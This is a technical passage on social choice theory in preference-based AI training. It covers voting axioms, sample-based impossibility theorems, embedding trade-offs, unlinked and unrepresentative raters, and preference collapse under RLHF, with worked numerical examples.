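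If w has this form, a change that every rater likes must raise the score, because the score is a sum of the raters' utilities with no negative multipliers. Otherwise, some change that every rater likes fails to raise the score, by a standard theorem on linear inequalities.

In the worked example, the two groups have weights (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and training gave the reward model weights w = (0.259, 0.024). The only combination of the two groups' weights that equals w is 0.024 × (1, 1) − 0.235 × (−1, 0). The reward model therefore counts the smaller group's utility negatively, which is why it can give a lower score to a response that both groups consider better.

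The test also shows that unanimity extends to new people more easily than to new responses. If w passes for the sampled raters, it passes for any population that includes them, since everyone else can be given a multiplier of zero. Adding people can only reduce the number of unanimous preferences. But a reward model can match every unanimous preference in its training data and still violate one that involves a new response.

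**Consistency** is the counterpart of separability for rules that pick a winner. Dai and Fleisig require that if f scores a above a′ by more than ε when trained on every sufficiently large subset of voters, it also does so when trained on all of them. Taken literally, every rule satisfies this, because the whole population is one of its own subsets. If the subsets must be smaller than the whole population, Bradley-Terry training can violate the condition. In the example from Noothigattu and colleagues, training on either of two data sets put a above c, but training on both together put c above a. That reversal needed uneven numbers of comparisons. With equal numbers and unrestricted scores, the order follows average win rates, so an alternative that is ahead in every part of the data is ahead overall.

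Their third axiom, **Condorcet consistency**, replaces majorities with average utility. If the population's average utility for a exceeds its average for a′ by more than ε, then f(a) must exceed f(a′) by more than ε. Dai and Fleisig say that the average captures the idea of majority preference, but the two can conflict. Suppose there is one feature, and three voters give it weights of 0.1, 0.1 and −1. Let a have the value 1 and a′ the value 0:

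| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of a | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.27 |
| Utility of a′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three voters prefer a, so a is the Condorcet winner. For any margin below 0.27, the restated axiom requires f to score a′ higher. No rule can satisfy both this axiom and the classical one with the same name.

The new axiom is a utilitarian requirement, which may be reasonable. It agrees with majority rule when weights are spread symmetrically around their average, as in a normal distribution, but can disagree when a minority cares much more than the majority. Noisy labels can also favour the utilitarian answer. If these three voters chose with Bradley-Terry noise, a would win only 44% of the labels, and training would favour a′.

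### Learning from a sample of people and questions

Restating an axiom for the whole population doesn't show that a rule can satisfy it after seeing only a sample. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats generalizing from the sample to the population as a problem in statistical learning.

In Qiu's model, each person ranks the N possible outcomes of every issue in a large, possibly infinite set. The rule's only input is a sample S of pairs, each consisting of a random issue and a random person's ranking of its outcomes. Its output must rank the outcomes of every issue, including those outside the sample, and must come from a limited candidate space, such as the combinations of rankings that some setting of a reward model can produce. For pairwise labels, an issue is a prompt with two responses and N is 2. Because issues and people are sampled together, the model covers new responses,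 new prompts and new people at once.

Qiu measures a candidate by its agreement rate, the chance that it matches a random person's choice on a random issue. For binary issues, the agreement rate in the sample is within t of the rate in the population for every candidate at once, except with probability q, provided that

$$|S|\;\ge\;\frac{c}{t^2}\,V\Big(\log V+\log\frac1t+\log\frac1q\Big).$$

Here c is an unspecified constant and V is the candidate space's VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. It is the largest number of issues on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of choices. A linear reward model with d features has a VC dimension of at most d, so doubling d requires slightly more than twice as many labels, and halving t requires slightly more than four times as many.

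Choosing the candidate that agrees with the most sampled labels therefore comes within 2t of the best agreement rate in the candidate space. Qiu calls this rule majority vote. For linear rankings of the responses to one prompt, with all pairs equally likely, it is the linear Kemeny rule from the previous section. Bradley-Terry training minimises a different loss, so the 2t guarantee does not cover it. The bound on the difference between sample and population still applies if the trained model is in the candidate space.

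This guarantee requires the developer to draw people at random from the population that matters, and issues in proportion to their importance. V must also be small relative to the number of labels, which is unlikely if training adjusts billions of parameters. The developer can assess one finished model more easily with fresh test labels, since 10,000 independent labels are enough to estimate its agreement rate to within about one percentage point, 19 times out of 20.

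A high agreement rate can also hide serious failures. In the earlier example where the unanimous pair accounted for one label in 600, reversing that pair lowers agreement by only 0.17 percentage points. Qiu therefore adds an axiom called probabilistic Pareto efficiency. Suppose two candidates differ only in how they order two outcomes of one issue, and everyone prefers the same order. The chance that the rule picks the worse candidate must then shrink exponentially as the sample grows.

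Majority vote satisfies Qiu's axiom, although Ge and colleagues proved that linear Kemeny violates ordinary unanimity. The results are compatible because Qiu's axiom applies only when the rule could correct one ranking without changing anything else, which shared parameters often prevent. Qiu chose this weaker condition because a population can be unanimous on two issues even when no candidate satisfies both preferences.

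### An Arrow-like theorem for samples

With three or more outcomes per issue, Qiu proves a version of Arrow's theorem. If the candidate space contains every possible combination of rankings, no rule based on samples satisfies all of these conditions for every population:

- Probabilistic Pareto efficiency.
- Probabilistic independence. If two populations differ on only one issue and split the same way between two of its outcomes, the rule very probably orders those outcomes the same way in both.
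- Probabilistic convergence. If the population is not evenly split between two outcomes, the rule settles on one order as the sample grows.

There is no separate condition against dictators because the samples are anonymous, which prevents any minority from controlling the result. The proof reduces the problem to Arrow's by matching any election with an odd number of voters to a population with the same number of equal-sized groups, each of whose members all agree. With enough samples, convergence makes the rule behave almost like a fixed voting rule, to which Arrow's theorem applies.

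A second theorem covers restricted candidate spaces. Qiu calls the order "u above v" privileged if, whenever a permitted combination of rankings has v above u, swapping the two gives another permitted combination. Each privileged order gives an arrow from u to v. If the arrows for any issue form a loop through at least three outcomes, no rule can satisfy Pareto efficiency together with versions of the other two conditions that apply only to pairs privileged in both directions.

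A restriction can remove the conflict, as it does for the reward model from the previous section whose single feature was length. That model could rank the short, medium and long responses only from shortest to longest or the reverse. Swapping short and long turns one permitted ranking into the other, but swapping medium with either gives a ranking the model cannot produce. The only arrows therefore run between short and long, so there is no loop. A majority vote between the short and long responses satisfies all three conditions, but it never ranks the medium response first.

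Qiu proves a limited converse. For any pattern of arrows without such a loop, at least one candidate space with those arrows, and possibly others, has a rule that meets the conditions. It is not known whether every loop-free candidate space has such a rule.

If each pair of responses is a separate issue, N is 2 and independence imposes no constraint, so neither theorem applies, but the conflict remains. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Following the majority on each pair separately would match a random person's preference 67% of the time. A reward model must rank the responses, so it can match at most two of the three majorities, and its agreement rate is at most 56% no matter how many labels it is trained on.

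### The embedding decides which responses can differ

A reward model built on a coarse embedding might not detect such a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how the embedding changes the aggregation problem. They write the reward as r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y)), where φ is the embedding and the score head g turns it into a number. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same score, so the reward model treats them as a single alternative.

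Let P(y ≻ z) be the true win rate, and let P_φ(y ≻ z) be its average over all pairs of responses that φ cannot distinguish from y and z. The excess loss is the Bradley-Terry loss minus the lowest loss possible for a predictor that knows every win rate and need not use scores. Dong and colleagues show that it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L^*=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,z)))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

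Each KL term compares two probabilities for the same pair, and the average is over prompts and randomly drawn pairs. The embedding loss is the information lost by merging responses. The agreement cost measures how badly the scores fit the win rates that remain after merging. The split is exact because the reward model makes the same prediction for every pair that φ merges, so only the average win rate of those pairs affects the fit.

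Their three-response example uses the cycle above. The responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two-thirds of labels favour y₁ over y₂, two-thirds favour y₂ over y₃, and two-thirds favour y₃ over y₁.

An embedding that keeps only the first feature merges y₁ with y₃. One of them beats y₂ two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, so the merged alternative ties with y₂, and equal scores fit this tie perfectly. The merge removes both the cycle and all information about who prefers what.

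An embedding that keeps both features separates all three responses, but no scores can reproduce the cycle. A two-thirds win rate requires the winner's score to exceed the loser's by log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would then add up to about 2.08, but score differences around any loop must add up to zero. The best available scores are again all equal.

With all three responses equally common, the losses are as follows, with natural logarithms. The last column gives a lower bound that Dong and colleagues prove:

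| Features kept | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Both | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.012 |

In Condorcet's example, no scores can match all three majorities. A coarser embedding turns this impossibility into a trade-off. It removes the conflict from what the reward model can represent, but only by discarding the preferences that caused it. In this example, the preferences lost offset the conflict removed one for one, so the total doesn't change.

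### What the lower bound implies

For an embedding with d dimensions, the bound is

$$\text{excess loss}\;\ge\;2e_d+\tfrac12\Big(\log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}\Big)^{2}\,C_d(\delta).$$

Here e_d is the average squared difference between the true win rates and the merged ones. C_d(δ) is the weighted frequency with which, after merging, three randomly drawn responses form a Condorcet cycle in which every majority is at least δ above 50%. Each cycle has weight p(1 − p), where p is the win rate in its most lopsided pair. The excess loss is thus at least a multiple of the merging error plus a multiple of the weighted frequency of clear cycles. The table uses δ = 1/6, the largest margin at which the example still counts as a cycle.

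Dong and colleagues assume that the embeddings are nested, meaning each larger one preserves every distinction made by the smaller ones. They prove that e_d then never rises as d grows, and that a lower bound on the weighted frequency of cycles never falls. This does not prove that cycles become more frequent. The bound subtracts 3e_d/δ², with δ below ¼. Since at most a quarter of triples can form cycles and each has a weight of at most a quarter, the bound is positive only if the root-mean-square difference between the merged and true win rates is less than about 3.6 percentage points.

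They conclude that both the smallest and the largest embeddings can be suboptimal, but nesting rules this out for the lowest achievable loss. If a larger embedding preserves every distinction the smaller one makes, an unrestricted score head can ignore the added distinctions and reproduce any scores the smaller one allowed, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. The lower bound doesn't contradict this, because a bound can change while the quantity it bounds stays the same, as in the table.

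The bound also applies only to rewards whose predicted win rate for each pair is no further from 50% than the merged win rate. Ordinary training can violate this condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild. In the 55–45 population, the best-fitting scores predict that A beats B 37% of the time, outside the permitted range of 45% to 55%.

An agreement cost can also arise without a Condorcet cycle. In that population, majorities rank the responses A, B, C, yet an embedding that separates all three has an agreement cost of about 0.075, twice as much as in the cyclic example. A score head with limited flexibility, such as the linear ones that lead to the unanimity failures, can increase the agreement cost further.

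### Experiments and real embeddings

Dong and colleagues measured both losses on synthetic preferences and three real data sets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). They embedded the real items with pretrained sentence encoders, varied the number of dimensions, and gave the same score to all items that shared a reduced embedding.

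On all three real data sets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as dimensions were added. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though for MT-Bench the paper says only that it may be. The paper plots these results as curves without giving numerical values, so it is hard to tell how much a developer would gain by choosing the best number of dimensions.

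If the scores were fitted perfectly, the total could not rise beyond that point, because the embeddings are nested and each group has one free score. The most likely cause of the rise is incomplete fitting, since Dong and colleagues used gradient descent with shrinking steps. In their DPO experiments, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so those rewards were never refitted to the merged data. A larger embedding may still be worse in practice because it is harder to fit or needs more labels, but this familiar statistical problem would arise even if everyone agreed.

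Another difficulty is that real embeddings almost never merge different texts exactly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard language models give different texts different final representations, except at a vanishingly small set of parameter settings. It also reports no collisions in billions of tests on six models. Merging can still occur if developers round the numbers in the representations to save memory. Without merging, the embedding loss is zero whatever the number of dimensions, and all the excess loss counts as agreement cost.

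Near-merging is probably what matters in practice. If two responses have very similar embeddings, a smooth score head can't easily give them very different scores. The nesting assumption is of little use here, because two separately trained embeddings may each blur distinctions that the other makes clear. Neither then refines the other, and the theory doesn't predict which will give the better reward model.

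Dong and colleagues also examine whether repeated training could find a good balance by itself. In their model, each round fits the reward and then makes high-scoring responses more common in the next round's data. They prove that this does not necessarily reduce the merging error or the frequency of cycles, and that the process can settle only when all remaining responses have equal scores. Over ten rounds on synthetic data, the total excess loss rose. Ordinary RLHF may not behave this way, because the model's update lacks the KL penalty that holds responses near a fixed reference policy.

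A developer could avoid the constraint behind the agreement cost by training a model to predict the winner of each pair directly, instead of giving each response a single score. Such a model can represent cycles, but it may need more labels. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares the two approaches when a single score does describe people's preferences. With K responses and n labels on every pair, a reward model can estimate a response's score from all K − 1 comparisons that involve it, while an unrestricted pairwise model has only the n labels on each pair. With nine responses, each score is therefore based on eight times as many labels as each pairwise prediction. The pairwise model's errors can be larger, which gives policy training more mistakes to exploit, so some agreement cost may be worth accepting when labels are few and preferences are mostly consistent.

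## Unidentified and unrepresentative raters

In an election, each ballot records one voter's opinions, and the voters are the people who will live with the result. Neither is usually true of preference data. Developers rarely record who gave which label, so they may have only one bit of information per person, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. The raters are also a small hired sample.

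### Two meanings of anonymity

In social choice theory, a rule is **anonymous** if its result stays the same when any two voters exchange ballots. Borda and Copeland both satisfy this fairness condition. An anonymous rule doesn't use voters' names, but it still takes each voter's complete ranking as input.

A preference data set without rater identifiers is anonymous in a more damaging sense. It cuts every ballot into pairwise comparisons and mixes the pieces together. Consider two populations:

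| | Half of the raters | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Population 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B |

Raters split 50–50 on every pair in both populations, so labels that don't show which comparisons came from the same rater cannot distinguish the two populations. Yet nobody in the first population ranks B first, while half of the second does. Instant runoff would eliminate B in the first population and A in the second.

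Some classical rules survive this loss because they use only the pairwise totals. Social choice theorists call these C2 rules, and they include Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs and Kemeny. Instant runoff needs more than the totals, as do most methods that aim at proportional representation. Suppose a developer wants to show users two responses so that everyone sees their favourite. The right pair is A and C for the first population and B and C for the second, but both populations produce the same labels.

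### Why labels do not reveal average utility

Missing identifiers cause a further problem for a developer who wants to maximise average utility. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer y to z, and everyone reports their preference correctly. These are two of the many possibilities for what people gain or lose when the model gives y instead of z:

| | The 60 who prefer y | The 40 who prefer z | Average change |
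|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | gain 0.1 | lose 0.9 | −0.30 |
| Case 2 | gain 0.9 | lose 0.1 | +0.50 |

The labels are identical in both cases.

With Bradley-Terry noise, win rates carry some information about strength of preference. But if 90% of people gain 0.5 from y and 10% lose 6, y wins 56% of the labels even though it lowers average utility by 0.15. It would also win 56% if everyone gained 0.24.

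Halpern and colleagues state the general condition. Let F be the curve that turns a difference in one person's utilities into the probability of a label. The win rate is then an average over people:

$$P(y\succ z)=\mathbb{E}_i\Big[F\big(u_i(y)-u_i(z)\big)\Big]$$

If F is a straight line, F(t) = ½ + ct, the win rate equals ½ plus c times the average utility difference, so the developer can calculate the average difference from the labels. With c = ½, y would win 35% of the labels in case 1 and 75% in case 2. If F has any other shape, some populations have the same win rates but different average utilities. The logistic curve is not a straight line, and neither is the step function that describes people who always report their true preference.

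Shirali and colleagues prove a stronger result for anonymous labels. If F is continuous and there are at least two types of rater, no method can guarantee to rank responses by average utility better than chance, even if the number of labels may depend on how far apart the averages are. One of their proofs concentrates the same average gain in fewer and fewer people. If everyone gains 1 from y, y wins 73% of the labels. If a tenth of people gain 10 and the rest are indifferent, the average gain is still 1, but y wins only 55%. If one person in a hundred gains 100, y wins 50.5%. The split can therefore get arbitrarily close to 50/50 while the average gain stays the same.

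This proof assumes that utilities can grow without limit, so a known cap would block it. But the 56% example shows that moderate utilities can also mislead. How much welfare a developer can lose this way is a separate question.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers raters who have no preference but are forced to choose. A 60–40 split in favor of y could come from 20 raters who prefer y and 80 who pick at random. Letting raters answer "no difference" would distinguish this case from a real conflict.

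### Two answers from the same person

Some developers may care how evenly a response's benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities, is higher for the first. Applying such a criterion requires knowing how much utilities vary between people, which unlinked labels do not show.

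A second answer from each person can reveal what people disagree about. Suppose responses differ in formality and length. In one population, half the people want more formality, half want less, and nobody cares about length. In another, people are split the same way over length, and nobody cares about formality. If people toss a coin when they are indifferent, any single question about these features splits both populations evenly.

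The developer now asks everyone two questions. In both, one response is more formal than its rival, but it is longer in the first question and shorter in the second. In the first population, each person chooses the more formal response both times or neither time, while everyone in the second population chooses it exactly once. Each question still splits 50–50 in both populations, so the developer can tell them apart only by knowing which two answers came from the same person.

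Ge and colleagues prove that this works in general in linear social choice. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights in the population, but one is not enough to identify even its spread. They also show that one comparison is enough if raters say whether their preference is strong. In the example, everyone in the first population would report a strong preference on a question about formality alone, and nobody in the second would. Many data sets already record strength of preference.

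Learning about the population takes much less data than learning about each member of it. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, note that the number of varied pairwise comparisons needed to recover one person's weights grows with the number of features.

### When one answer is enough for the average

Ge and colleagues also prove that a single comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, assuming that everyone's vector of weights θ has length one. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which doesn't make that assumption.

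A symmetry argument shows why this matters. Let q be the difference between the features of two responses, and suppose the developer chooses questions so that q is equally likely to point in any direction. Reverse q where necessary, so that it always points from the rejected response to the chosen one. For a rater with weights θ, the average of these vectors points along θ:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\operatorname{sgn}(\theta\cdot q)\,q\big]=c_d\,\theta$$

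The constant c_d depends only on the number of features, so averaging over many raters who each answered one question gives c_d times the population's average weights. Those average weights determine the average utility of every response.

The assumption rules out the ambiguity in the 60–40 example. A person with little at stake between y and z must have more at stake on other features, and their answers to questions about those features will reveal this. But the assumption also gives everyone the same total intensity of feeling, so a person who barely cares about any answer counts as much as one who cares a great deal. That may be fair, but it is an ethical choice that the labels do not justify. The developer must also be able to generate pairs of responses that differ in any direction.

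### Correcting for variation

Shirali and colleagues let the strength of people's preferences vary freely. They use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate the variance V of the utility differences, and then approximate the win rate from V and the average difference m:

$$P(y\succ z)\approx\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V$$

Suppose half of all people gain 2 from y and the other half lose 1, for an average gain of 0.5. Then y wins 57% of the labels, which ordinary Bradley-Terry training treats as a gain of 0.30. Solving the corrected equation with the paper's formula for V gives 0.51.

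The correction is less reliable when a few people have very strong preferences. In the 56% example, it moves the estimate from 0.24 to 0.28, further from the true average of −0.15. The approximation assumes that most people's utilities are fairly close to the average, but a tenth of that population is far from it.

An exact method exists if someone from every type of rater labels every pair. The developer keeps only the pairs on which all the types agree. In the example with gains of 2 and losses of 1, both types choose y 24% of the time and both choose z 9% of the time. Before rounding, the ratio of these two frequencies is e, or about 2.72, and its natural logarithm is 1, the sum of the two utility changes. Dividing by the number of types gives the correct average, 0.5.

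This method throws away the other 68% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss that trains the policy directly can use the discarded pairs and still be exact. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more compute. Either way, the developer has to know every rater's type.

### Choosing the best of three

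Chidambaram and colleagues ask each person a single question with three options. Suppose three responses have the values 1, 0 and −1 on some feature. In one population, nobody cares about the feature. In a second, half the people give it a weight of 2 and the other half give it a weight of −2. With Bradley-Terry noise, both populations split 50–50 on every pair. When people choose the best of all three, the first population divides equally, while in the second each extreme response gets 44% and the middle one gets 12%.

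When a person chooses one option from three, we learn two comparisons from the same person, because they prefer their choice to each of the others. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that these choices can identify the whole distribution of weights.

Their experiment suggests that the practical gain may be modest. They simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each user made one choice. When users chose between two responses, the best model for each of the opposite personalities predicted its preferences with 52% and 55% accuracy. With three responses, both figures rose to 58%. Models trained on users whose personalities were known reached 76% and 77%. The theorem assumes unlimited users, while the experiment had a finite number and had to sort them into groups.

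*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies whether people who like one response also tend to like another. Suppose responses A and A′ are near-copies, response B is different, and every pair splits 50–50. If people's utilities for the three are independent and equally variable, each response is the favourite of a third of the population. If utilities for A and A′ almost always rise and fall together, B is the favourite of about half. Asking people to choose the best of the three can distinguish these cases, which pairwise labels cannot do.

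They also give an efficient estimation method. The amount of data it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, which is close to the best possible. But their bound contains the factor 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses. Since γ cannot exceed one-sixth, this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The bound describes how the data requirement grows, but it would be useless for deciding how many labels to buy.

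All these results depend on assumptions about people's utilities and the questions they answer:

| Result | Each person provides | What the data identify | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | One comparison | Average weights | Linear utilities, weights of length one, questions in every direction |
| Ge and colleagues | Two comparisons, or one with its strength | Full distribution of weights | The same |
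| Chidambaram and colleagues | Best of three | Full distribution of weights | Linear utilities, Bradley-Terry-style noise, features that vary freely around zero, questions unrelated to the rater's type, few extreme weights |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | Best of three | Average utilities and their correlations | Utilities with a joint normal distribution, and a fixed overall scale |
| Shirali and colleagues | Two comparisons | Approximate average utility | Bradley-Terry noise, moderate variation between people |

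Linear utility is probably the hardest of these assumptions to defend for ordinary text, because it requires an embedding in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same features.

Developers can also record how long each rater takes to answer. Halpern and colleagues note that response times can indicate how strong a preference is. If the 40 people who stand to lose 0.9 answer faster than the 60 who stand to gain 0.1, the timing shows who has more at stake. This only works if quick answers reflect strong preferences, but a long response also takes longer to read, and a bored rater may click quickly without having any preference.

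### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Some egalitarian criteria need more than linked labels. Suppose one person has utility 4 for y and 2 for z, and another has utility 1 for y and 2 for z. A rule that helps the worst-off person picks z, because the lowest utility is 2 under z and 1 under y. Adding 5 to both of the second person's utilities doesn't change that person's choices, but the rule now picks y.

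Comparisons reveal only differences between a person's utilities, so no number of them can show where zero lies on that person's scale. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a score computed from people's utilities for a response avoids this problem only if it is a weighted sum, such as the average. Maximising the lowest utility and maximising Nash welfare both require someone to choose a zero for each person. In the model of Ge and colleagues, the embedding sets the zero, because a response whose features are all zero has zero utility for everyone.

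Minimax regret avoids the problem by using only differences in utility. A group's regret is the utility it loses when the developer does not choose the policy best for it, and the rule minimises the largest regret. In the two-person example it picks y with or without the added 5, because the second person loses 1 under y, while the first person loses 2 under z.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested a version of this rule on simulated users who answered survey questions in proportion to real answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each user answered 32 questions, which let the method sort users into groups without knowing their countries. The largest regret of any group was 1.73, compared with 3.18 under ordinary DPO. This supports linking each rater's labels, although 32 answers per person is far more than the theorems require.

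### Who the raters are

Even if every label were linked to the rater who gave it, the labels would describe only those raters. OpenAI's 2022 training data came from about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Two randomly chosen people would agree that often if people split 84–16 on every comparison.

A skewed sample can change the winner. In the population where 55% rank the responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, the Borda rule puts B first. It puts A first instead if the first group makes up more than two-thirds of the hired raters, a sampling error of about 12 percentage points. The Copeland rule is more fragile. Its winner changes from A to B if the first group's share of the raters falls below half, an error of just over 5 points. Collecting more labels from the same raters would make the developer more confident in the wrong winner.

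If developers record who the raters are, they can adjust for the imbalance. Suppose the first group supplies 70% of the raters but makes up only 55% of the population. Developers can restore the population's proportions by weighting each of that group's labels by 55/70, or about 0.79, and each of the other group's by 45/30, or 1.5. This works only if the recorded characteristic is related to people's preferences and the sampled members of each group are typical of that group. For example, weighting by country would not help if the disagreement were between old and young people.

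Quality control can also change whose judgments are included. Ghafouri and colleagues found that discarding inconsistent raters can reverse majority verdicts. A developer who discards raters without recording anything about them has no way to notice that the mix of raters has changed.

Some researchers have built data sets with these problems in mind. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, covers 1,500 people from 75 countries and links each person's ratings to a survey about their background and views. Meta's Community Alignment, from 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries.

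Meta's researchers also surveyed 15,000 people and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading language models did. A broader sample of raters is therefore not enough by itself, because people can't show that their values differ if all the responses they compare reflect the same values. To address this, the researchers generated more varied responses.

None of this determines whose preferences should count. Election law defines the electorate before anyone votes. In AI training, a developer could choose current users, the adult population of a country, or everyone the model's answers might affect, and these groups may prefer different responses. Shirali and colleagues regard how to weight different people as a social and policy question, and add that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

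The result seldom affects hired raters, so they have less reason than voters to answer strategically, but also less reason to think carefully.

### Written principles as voters

Hollender and Kraiczy propose a different electorate, made up of the written principles in a method such as Constitutional AI. Each principle would count as a vote for whichever response satisfies it better.

This restores several assumptions of the classical model. The voters form a short, known list, and the developer can count every one, so the sample is the whole electorate. A feedback model can judge any pair of responses on any principle, so complete ballots are possible. The proposal also keeps a separate set of comparisons for each principle, so the developer can see when all the principles agree, which should happen often with only three.

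The feedback model in Constitutional AI returns only one probability for each pair of responses, so its judgments under each separate principle are lost, just as individual opinions are lost when human labels aren't linked to the raters who gave them. To recover these judgments, a developer would have to query the model about each principle separately and store every answer, which multiplies the number of queries by the number of principles.

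Better data about the voters would not fix the unanimity failure either, since the counterexample involving detail and accuracy requires only two voters with different weights. A trained reward model can therefore score one response higher than another even when it is both less helpful and more harmful.

The proposal also makes the anonymity axiom harder to justify, because the duty to treat people equally doesn't extend to sentences in a document. A developer may reasonably want harmlessness to outweigh politeness. With equal votes, splitting one principle into "be helpful" and "be useful" would also double its influence. Someone therefore has to choose the principles and their weights, and people who disagree about individual responses are likely to disagree about those choices too.

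## Many prompts, random answers and repeated rounds

An election produces one decision, whereas feedback training produces a policy that answers a vast number of prompts, draws each answer at random, and often becomes the starting point for another round of training. Two training methods can therefore rank the same response highest and still produce very different behaviour.

### How a majority becomes a probability

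The formula for the ideal policy comes from rearranging the training objective. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

Solving the first equation for the reward gives r(y) = τ log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tau\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

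Z does not depend on π. The KL term on the right is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

Now suppose that a share p of raters prefer y to z, and that the reward model fits this share exactly. The score gap is then log(p/(1 − p)), and training changes the odds to

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(z)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\tau}.$$

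A weak penalty raises the odds in the population to a high power. If y and z are the only responses and the reference policy produces them equally often, the trained policy produces y this often:

| Raters who prefer y | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-disappearance of minority preferences **preference collapse**. They point out that the policy matches the reward model's win rates only if τ is 1 and the reference policy makes all responses equally likely. Real reference policies are far from uniform. As an earlier example showed, a response that everyone prefers can stay rare if it starts out rare.

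Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), which rewards variety and makes the ideal policy proportional to exp(r(y)). This failed badly when applied to every possible string of words, because nearly all strings are meaningless. On the small model OPT-1.3B, perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is, word by word) rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary training. They then gave the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy. This version reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B. The experiment compared the policies only with the reward model, so it did not measure how well either policy matched people.

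Xiao and colleagues also sampled pairs of responses from the reference policy and found that one response often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect length is the cause, since a response's probability shrinks with every added word. But comparing individual responses probably exaggerates the imbalance, because users are affected by how often the model gives a particular answer in any wording. A long answer can have a huge number of very improbable paraphrases that together are as common as a short answer.

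### Which distribution to aim for

In their later paper on voting axioms, Xiao and colleagues argue that language models need criteria for distributions, because the classical axioms mostly concern rankings and winners. They propose three:

- **Preference matching.** If some distribution produces every pair of responses y and z in the ratio P(y ≻ z) to P(z ≻ y), the rule must return it. Such a distribution exists exactly when the win rates fit a Bradley-Terry model.
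- **Preference equivalence.** If renaming the responses can turn y into z without changing the profile, y and z must have equal probabilities. In a symmetric Condorcet cycle of three responses, each must get one third.
- **Group preference matching.** Divide the raters into groups whose preferences each fit a Bradley-Terry model. Find the matching distribution for each group, and average these distributions in proportion to group size.

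Xiao and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training satisfies preference matching and preference equivalence but not group preference matching. They assume that the model produces each response y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). As the table above shows, a policy trained with a weak penalty does not produce responses in these proportions, so it can violate preference matching even when the reward model is perfect.

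Under the group criterion, a single rater with a complete ranking counts as a group, and that rater's matching distribution always returns their favourite. If every rater is in a separate group, each response is therefore chosen with probability equal to its share of first places. This is random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and follows their choice.

In the population where 55 raters rank the responses A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A, the criterion requires 55% A, 45% B and no C. The fitted scores for A, B and C are 0, 0.53 and −0.99, which give about 33% A, 55% B and 12% C, even though every rater prefers B to C.

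Xiao and colleagues also state that every valid division into groups gives the same distribution. This seems to require that the model fit each group's full rankings, not just its win rates. If half the raters rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair is tied. Treating everyone as one group would then give each response a probability of one third, while treating the two halves as separate groups would give A and C a probability of one half each.

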